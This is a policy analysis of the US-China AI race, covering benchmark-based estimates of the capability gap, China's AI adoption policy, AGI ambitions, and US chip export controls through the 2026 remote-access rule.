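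The measured gap between two models depends largely on how difficult the test is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos 92.9. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos 80.1. Good models all score near the top of an easy test, so it shows little difference between them.

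Epoch AI and CAISI deal with this by using item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing people who sat different exams. Epoch's version gives each model one number for ability, C. Each test gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results at once, so a good score on a hard test raises a model's estimated ability more than the same score on an easy one. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with even odds on a task would solve it about 91 percent of the time after gaining 400 points.

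*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two ways to express a gap in ability as months. The backward-looking gap is the time since the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is the time China will take to match today's best American model, which requires a forecast. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking. Because ability rises in jumps as new models are released, a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones. An analyst can either give the time since each of those two releases as a range or fit smooth trend lines to both countries' best models and measure the time between the lines.

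Measured by how long ago US models reached the same level, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Most of that record predates 2026. In April, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 trailed by about eight months. In July, it found that GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2.

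CAISI tends to rate Chinese models lower than their developers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test, whose answers could not have leaked into the training data. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes a similar mismatch for DeepSeek V4. CAISI is an agency of one of the competitors, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, but a private test is the right way to evaluate models that have been trained on the public ones. Chinese companies don't seem to overstate their results more than others do. SPAR found that developers' own scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries.

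In July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, and estimates of the American lead split. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" that lead, pointing to its first place in a test of building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the conventional estimate of six to eight months no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

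scaling01 calculated the gap for Kimi K3 in two ways. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary estimate using Epoch's method, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The second figure is the better guide to general ability, because it takes account of how hard each test is, although it rests on only a handful of results.

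Hacking tests found a wider difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing institutes, tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models were able to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

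Nothing as thorough has appeared since August. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily in October that the gap was two to three months, and Ahmed warned in November that it could reach nine. A gap of about five or six months in general ability fits the summer's better measurements. The gap was smaller for everyday programming, and it may have widened since the summer if the reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are real.

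### What unreleased models hide

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies don't release their best models right away. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February. The company announced it on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June. Anyone judging by public releases saw that level of ability at least 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

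Chinese companies also use their models internally before release, so the gap between public releases is distorted only by the difference between the American and Chinese delays. scaling01 thinks American laboratories test for safety much more thoroughly and that this could add about a month to the true gap. The difference could be larger now that American companies withhold models because of their cyberattack capabilities. When they do, China appears to be catching up even if the true gap is growing. If Chinese companies withheld models, the gap would look larger than it is, but those that need attention and customers have less reason to do so.

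For trade, it is right to compare public models, because customers can only buy what is on sale. But the argument for being first depends on the models that do AI research, which are internal. The forward-looking gap gives some idea of how the two comparisons differ. On the trend lines scaling01 drew in July, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027. That is 11 months after its announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14, and about twice the backward-looking gap.

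### Six months ahead, four months to copy

Suppose country A's best models are six months ahead of country B's, and B can copy any new advance four months after A makes it. Once B has worked through the backlog, A's lead will shrink to four months and stay there. The lead would remain at six months only if B couldn't start copying a model until its release and A waited two months to release each one.

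How much those months matter depends on how fast AI is improving. One common measure is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a person would need. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months. The ratio of the two countries' task lengths is then 2^(lead / doubling time). A's models can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as B's today, and twice as long once the lead has settled at four months.

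If growth keeps this pace, the ratio stays at two indefinitely. A gets four months' exclusive use of each advance, during which it can win the first customers and look for weaknesses in B's software. But A must keep advancing to keep its lead, and if it stopped, B would catch up in four months. It is less clear whether B could then keep advancing alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from American models and technology. A follower that relies mainly on copying would slow down soon after the leader did.

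If growth accelerates, the same lead in months becomes a much larger lead in ability, provided B still takes four months to copy:

| Doubling time | A's advantage with a six-month lead | A's advantage with a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 16 times |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, though Opus 4.6 was only four months older. Mythos had appeared in those four months, and on the Chrome test it earned 57 percent of the available marks, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

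At the speed Aschenbrenner imagined, a decade of progress in a year, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. This is the strict race described in the previous section, and A might well have won it. But A would still have only four months to turn its AI capabilities into power before B's own acceleration began.

The table also assumes that copying never gets faster, which is doubtful, because B would have AI researchers too. If they cut B's copying time to one month while A's doubling time fell to one month, A's advantage would stay at two times however fast both countries moved. Zhang describes China's present lag as roughly one generation of models. As generations get shorter, A pulls away if the lag stays at four months, but not if it stays at one generation. The record so far is not enough to tell which is more likely, because nobody has yet followed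 a leader whose AI did most of its research. To copy faster, B would also need enough chips to run its AI researchers, and China has far fewer chips than the United States.

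## Leadership as the widest use of AI

If rivals can copy a new model within months, a country may gain more from using AI well than from building it first. By this measure, the leader is the country that gets AI into the most factories, offices, hospitals and homes. But wide use has two meanings, because Chinese planners mostly care about use at home, while David Sacks cares about whose chips and models foreigners use.

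### Who gained from machine tools

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the fullest case for domestic use in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and can be used almost everywhere. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding explained that such a technology has a major effect only when it reaches its potential users, which for electricity means nearly every sector of the economy.

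Ding disputes the older theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries, such as cotton, steel or chemicals, and collecting the profits. He thinks one industry is too small to lift a whole economy. A general-purpose technology can do it, but slowly, because firms have to reorganise and workers have to learn new skills. A country therefore most needs a large supply of ordinary engineers, along with the colleges and technical standards that let them work in any firm, and a few brilliant laboratories can't substitute for those engineers.

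One of Ding's main cases is the rise of the United States before 1914. Around 1800 British engineers such as Henry Maudslay built some of the first precision machine tools, which cut metal parts for other machines. American gunmakers developed the tools further to produce parts so uniform that workers could assemble a gun without filing each piece to fit. By the 1850s the British government was buying American machinery for its own rifle factory. American firms later used the method to make sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and colleges founded with federal land grants after 1862 trained many mechanical engineers.

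Germany had the better scientists, but the United States gained more economically. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, an industry that began with a British discovery, and no American won the Nobel Prize in chemistry until 1914. Yet by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, American output per person rose from about three-quarters of Britain's in 1870 to 8 percent above it in 1913, when it was also 45 percent above Germany's.

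This is good evidence that a country can lead in science and still fall behind in output. It is weaker evidence that machine tools made the difference, because the United States also had abundant land and coal, mass immigration and a huge internal market. Americans also invented many of the later tools.

Ding's theory doesn't automatically favour China. In a 2023 article, he argued that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

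### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

China's government has built its AI policy around fixing that weakness. Its cabinet, the State Council (2025), published the AI Plus initiative in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and cooperation with other countries. It set three dates:

| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70 percent uptake of new smart devices and AI agents |
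| 2030 | More than 90 percent uptake, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China has fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society" |

*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, which is stronger than the official wording. The smart devices covered by the target include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables. The State Council didn't specify whether the percentages refer to people, firms or devices, and a family that bought a new phone but never used its AI features might count towards the target.

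The methods are more concrete than the targets. Beijing wants national centres where industries can test applications, more government purchasing, and rules that allow for failed experiments. It also wants universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. In September 2026 the industry ministry added a plan to extend AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028, as Xinhua reported in *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026).

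VandeHei traces much of this to weakness at home. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, which makes robots attractive. But youth unemployment is about 19 percent, and automation could raise it. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, warned in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that fully embracing AI does not guarantee success. Firms can buy AI to please officials without becoming more productive.

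The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, sets national priorities until 2030 and repeats much of AI Plus. It also mentions AGI, which AI Plus did not. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has the phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" at the end of a sentence that encourages several other technologies, including AI agents and robots. The plan gives no date, budget or responsible organisation for this exploration. A separate list of scientific goals includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science, while its AI entry covers chips, basic software and algorithms.

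*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's close reading of the plan, calls this the first use of the term in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. It describes the wording as deliberately cautious, since "exploring pathways" implies neither an early date nor confidence in one method. The looser meaning of the Chinese term makes the phrase even vaguer.

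In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant said that the reference to AGI matters more in a five-year plan than in earlier documents, because officials' promotion criteria usually follow the plan's priorities. This is reasonable, but it applies more strongly to adoption. An official can show that more local factories use AI, whereas nobody has set a target for exploring AGI.

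### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

Chan told Congress in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The spending fits that view, because China's largest AI companies invest far less than their American counterparts and robotics is a main target of the state's new venture fund.

China's compute policy also suggests that it is putting wide use of AI ahead of building AGI quickly. The Five-Year Plan provides for a national system to monitor and schedule computing power, partly to make it cheaper for small companies, whereas a government trying to build AGI quickly would probably concentrate its scarce chips on one or two developers. For the very largest clusters, which a frontier developer would need, the plan provides only for feasibility studies. Officials put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June, or about two sextillion calculations a second, according to Xinhua's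 *China Focus* (2026). That national total doesn't show how much any one laboratory can use. The government could later use the scheduling system to direct chips to a single project, but there is no sign yet that it has.

Beijing does run one crash programme, to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. It shows that Chinese leaders will concentrate resources on a technology they consider urgent, and so far they haven't done this for AGI. The chip programme would also give them the hardware for AGI if they changed their minds.

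The companies are much more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its main goal, and has since talked about superintelligence. Zhipu, which sells its GLM models as Z.ai, also says it is aiming for AGI. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who came from OpenAI, wants to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. Not everyone in the industry expects AGI soon. Baidu's Robin Li once predicted that it would not arrive before 2034.

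Talk of building AGI helps attract staff and investors in China, as it does in California, but Chinese scientists are also doing research towards it. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study by CSET at Georgetown University, searched Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant body of work dealt with possible forerunners of AGI. The study concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

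Some analysts think the Chinese government is already pursuing general intelligence too. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing wants both to control general intelligence and to spread it through the economy, and regards each goal as helping the other. It cites AI Plus and the way the state mobilises laboratories and companies together. The two goals are compatible, but the numerical targets in AI Plus are for uptake, and a government that only wanted better factories would also support frontier models.

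Outsiders may be looking for the wrong kind of AGI in China. Some Beijing scientists proposed in 2021 that AGI might come from AI agents that learn by acting in a physical environment. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a trial of this approach in Wuhan, with plans to extend it nationwide. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a movement for AGI that began among researchers short of compute and is gaining influence with top policymakers. If Beijing decides to race, ChinaTalk expects it to pursue something different from the software superintelligence American laboratories envision.

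Most likely, several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with limited means, while the government hedges by supporting their research but putting most of its effort into AI adoption. That policy could change quickly. A decision to pool chips for one developer would be stronger evidence of a change than new wording in a government plan.

### The American technology stack

The American version of leadership through adoption is about market share. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, recounts Sacks's view that the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses the American technology stack and losing if 80 percent uses China's. A technology stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs, from chips and data centres up to models and applications.

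The July 2025 AI Action Plan turned this into policy. It proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, on the reasoning that countries unable to buy them would turn to China. The sales would fund the next generation of products, and customers who had built their systems around American chips would find it expensive to switch.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND support the aim but doubt the method. American companies invest where customers can pay, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to subsidised Chinese systems that are "good enough". China is courting the same countries. The AI cooperation plan it issued in July 2026 includes help for developing countries and wider access to computing services and open-source models, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation,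 development* (2026).

This version of leadership conflicts with denial. The main argument for selling chips to China is that if Washington keeps a chip from a Chinese developer, Huawei may make the sale instead. Chan adds that export controls have pushed Chinese AI companies to develop their software together with Chinese chipmakers, in a closed loop without American technology. A supporter of denial would consider a Chinese laboratory struggling with inferior chips a success, while someone counting users of the American stack would see a lost customer that is helping a competitor improve.

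The Action Plan tried to combine wide use of American AI with denying China chips, since it also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Washington can deny chips to China and sell them to everyone else only if it can tell when a Chinese company is using chips in another country. The checks this requires make American products less attractive to the countries Washington wants to win over.

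### Who uses AI, and whose

The United States leads the world in building AI but is only a middling user of it. Microsoft estimated that 33.0 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, ranking the country 21st, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The rate was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 percent in Singapore and 40.6 percent in South Korea, against a world average of 18.8 percent.

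A good comparison with China is hard to find. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population, but that figure is old and comes from a different kind of survey. In both numbers, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe also counts the same as an engineer who uses AI all day, while Ding's theory is about use like the engineer's.

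In factories, China has a clearer lead in machines than in AI. VandeHei notes that more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. Many industrial robots, however, repeat fixed movements and need no AI. A vice minister said in August that AI was "largely integrated" across the industrial chain, a claim with no measurement behind it. American companies are also strong in some physical uses of AI. Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving technology, but thinks American robotics firms may struggle to match Chinese production.

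Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 cites a spring report by Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, which found that Chinese models account for 41 percent of the site's downloads, ahead of American ones. Downloads measure interest better than use, because a developer may try a model once and drop it.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, measures use directly by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* reported that in the week to 22 November, the six Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

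OpenRouter's figures greatly understate American use because they leave out consumer apps and the services that developers sell directly or through cloud companies. Token counts also don't measure revenue. Many businesses now send simple tasks to cheap models and difficult ones to expensive models, so a Chinese model can process far more text than an American one but earn much less. Yicai Global, a Chinese outlet, acknowledges that Chinese developers struggle to turn their traffic into revenue. The figures support a Chinese lead in cheap, open models, but not in the AI market as a whole.

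The two meanings of adoption can lead to opposite conclusions about the same customer. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Sacks would have to count that as a loss for the American stack. Under Ding's theory, it is a small gain for the United States, because an American firm is getting useful work from AI at low cost. Anyone can also run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an American data centre, and then the model is the only Chinese layer of the stack.

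### If adoption comes too late

Ding's theory is hardest to defend if AI progress accelerates itself. Machine tools took decades to change the balance between the United States and Britain, and AI Plus runs until 2035. At the speed Aschenbrenner imagined, the country at the frontier might gain a decisive advantage before the country using AI more widely saw much return. According to ChinaTalk, most American frontier laboratories now expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement.

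Sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the work of adoption itself. It could connect itself to a company's records, rewrite old software and show the staff what to do. Countries would then depend less on the large supply of ordinary engineers that Ding considers decisive, and a late adopter could catch up quickly.

Early adoption would still have some value, because a firm that has already organized its records and changed its routines can often switch to a new model in days. Robots, power plants and factories take longer to build, and VandeHei argues that if China caught up in models and chips, it could put advanced AI to work across society faster than the United States.

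That argument depends on China having access to advanced AI. As long as it is only a few months behind, it can put nearly the best models into a very large industrial economy. If the US lead grew sharply and copying became harder, Chinese factories would be full of AI several generations old, and cyberattacks using newer models could hit them long before the 2035 target.

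## Denying China chips and computing power

Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can get, because how far Chinese models trail American ones depends heavily on that supply. Keeping a rival from inputs it needs is called denial. Washington also restricts investment, people and models, but it mainly targets chips because they are much harder to copy than ideas.

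### What denial assumes

Denial assumes that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back, and there is good reason to think it does. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, and the need may grow as AI does more of the research. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that better AI lets a country turn spare chips into extra researchers, or extra workers for its economy and armed forces, by running more copies of a model. Parrack therefore considers America's real advantage to be its compute, about nine times China's, rather than its models' lead of a few months.

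Denial also depends on China lacking good alternatives to buying American chips. China can make its own chips, smuggle American ones, rent American ones abroad or use fewer chips more efficiently. Efficiency helps China least in catching up, because American laboratories can use the same methods on many more chips.

The assumption about time causes the most disagreement. A new control leaves China with every chip it already has, so the effect is small at first. It grows as American companies install newer chips, and shrinks again if Chinese factories learn to make comparable ones. Denial makes most sense to people who expect the decisive years of AI development to come before Chinese factories catch up.

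Supporters of denial also differ over what it should achieve. Some want the largest possible lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and now needed "as large of a lead as possible". Others want to keep China from gaining a particular ability that would be dangerous in its hands, such as using AI to break into most of the world's software.

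The United States can preserve its lead by building faster, even while China gets more chips. But building faster doesn't stop China from getting enough chips to develop a dangerous ability, and more efficient methods reduce the number it needs. Suppose an ability takes 90,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. A country with 10,000 chips will have the ability in two years without buying any more. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival from developing a dangerous ability but probably can't prevent it. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix the software flaws that a model like Mythos can find.

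### From October 2022 to the H200

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which did most AI calculations as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly, so it could sell them without a licence.

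The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, closed this gap a year later. Its 2023 revision kept the licence requirement for all of China and tightened the technical limits, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reported. BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. From 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even outside the country, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It calculates slowly but has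 fast memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to almost the whole world. Close allies could have bought freely, most other countries would have faced quotas, and China would have remained barred. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. For the next 18 months,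 no quota limited the number of chips going to places such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies could rent them.

The administration also changed its mind about the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

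In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory. It is about twice as fast as Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, according to Somala and Bye's figures.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter has to certify that the sales won't delay any American customer's order. An independent US laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China may not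 exceed half the number shipped to US customers.

The 50 percent cap protects an American lead, but it doesn't keep China below any fixed level, because China's allowance grows with American purchases. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a far more modest aim than Sullivan's.

### Megaspeed and rented chips

Remote access means renting computing power in a data centre elsewhere. American export law long allowed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Southeast Asia, as long as the company buying them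 wasn't Chinese. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Washington was preparing to end this.

Rentals became a scandal in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department had also reportedly delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

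Huang resigned at the board's request, but the board brought him back less than two weeks later, on 23 November. Within hours, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, which in effect bars them from buying advanced American chips without a licence. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the listing to suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The official notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

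### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 15 November, in the middle of the scandal and days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November even though the public can still comment. The Treasury and the National Security Council took over drafting the rule from BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Rhodium Group considers it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term.

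The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) puts the main duty on whoever ships or transfers the chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. This applies wherever the data centre is, and even if it supplies the power through a middleman. The same requirement covers customers from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

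"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. BIS counts sites that work as one system together, so an operator can't get under the limit by dividing its chips among connected buildings. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of the same calculating speed to train V3, the model behind R1, so the limit is low enough to cover training runs far smaller than today's largest. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be enough to run models, but it would be awkward for training a large one because training chips need to exchange data constantly.

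An operator that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence. Operators that already had Chinese customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. BIS will decide each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, so the administration can still permit rentals. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for social media users. That exemption will be hard to police, because a chip used for recommendations can train a language model at other times.

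The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whoever the customer is:

- Indonesia
- Malaysia
- Singapore
- Thailand
- Brazil

Companies with American headquarters or an American parent do not need a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions.

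The rule makes it harder for chip foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs, to accept orders from unfamiliar designers. The danger of such orders became obvious in 2024, when analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component that TSMC had made, despite the ban on supplying Huawei. Another designer appeared to have placed the order. Since 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so was to have a packaging company on a US list of approved companies vouch for the chip.

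The new rule closes some of these routes to chip designers based or owned in countries that need a licence for AI chips. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that Washington wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. It also reports worries in South Korea, where Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies used the approved-packager route to process foreign designers' orders quickly.

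The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It leaves at least one large gap, because Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Outside the United States, the rule had quick effects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans for related projects.

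### How wide the compute gap could become

Estimates of the current compute gap are fairly close. Parrack put it at nine to one in October, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by the analyst Dan Wang, put American capacity at roughly seven times China's in November. The estimates may differ partly because of how each counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Rhodium Group's December scenarios show how policy could change the ratio. They compare all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. The gap peaks at seven times in 2027 and then narrows. In the strict scenario, Washington stops unlicensed rentals and smuggling and withdraws the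 H200 licences. The gap then doubles from six times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the result depends on how successfully China expands its own chip production:

| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If American compute is fixed at 100 units, strict enforcement takes away about 13 or 14 units of Chinese compute whether or not Chinese production takes off. China has 20 units under the transactional policy and 6 under the strict one if its production stays weak, and 33 and 20 if production grows fast. The multiples make the strict policy look far more powerful when production is weak. Fast growth in production adds about as much compute under either policy as strict enforcement removes. American enforcement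 and Chinese manufacturing therefore matter about equally in these numbers, but Washington directly controls only enforcement.

The main objection to strict enforcement is that it would push China to make its own chips faster. Suppose this is completely right, so that Chinese production grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under a transactional policy. By the table's figures, the gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under both policies, but strict enforcement would have produced a wider gap in 2027, twelvefold instead of sevenfold. After 2030 strict enforcement would become the less effective policy, because China would have the factories to keep expanding, while the transactional policy would have left it dependent on American suppliers.

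Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is more likely than either one. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House could keep Washington from committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance regardless.

### A short window or a push towards self-reliance

The case for strictly enforcing chip controls now rests mostly on the prospect of recursive self-improvement. If America's compute advantage will soon decide which country achieves it first, as Anthropic and many China hawks believe, controls that work for three years may be enough.

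Huang and other critics expect no such decisive moment, so they see little value in a three-year advantage and think the harms of denial will outlast it. They argue that denying China chips gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and reduces American companies' revenue. It also gives up leverage, they argue, because a China that depended on American compute would have to worry about losing it.

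Both sides made DeepSeek's R1 their favourite example. Critics of the controls saw a company short of chips that had learned to do more with fewer. Training V3 took about two months on 2,048 chips and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. But those chips were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the rules were revised in 2023. R1 therefore shows that the first rule left a loophole, but it is weak evidence of how well a Chinese laboratory can do without advanced American chips.

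DeepSeek's behaviour suggests that efficiency is a poor substitute for compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, failed and gone back to Nvidia's. The company now reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Together, they would have nearly 40 times the processing speed of the cluster that trained V3. The plan shows that even the company best known for needing few chips wants far more computing power, though if it succeeds, it will also support Huang's prediction about self-reliance.

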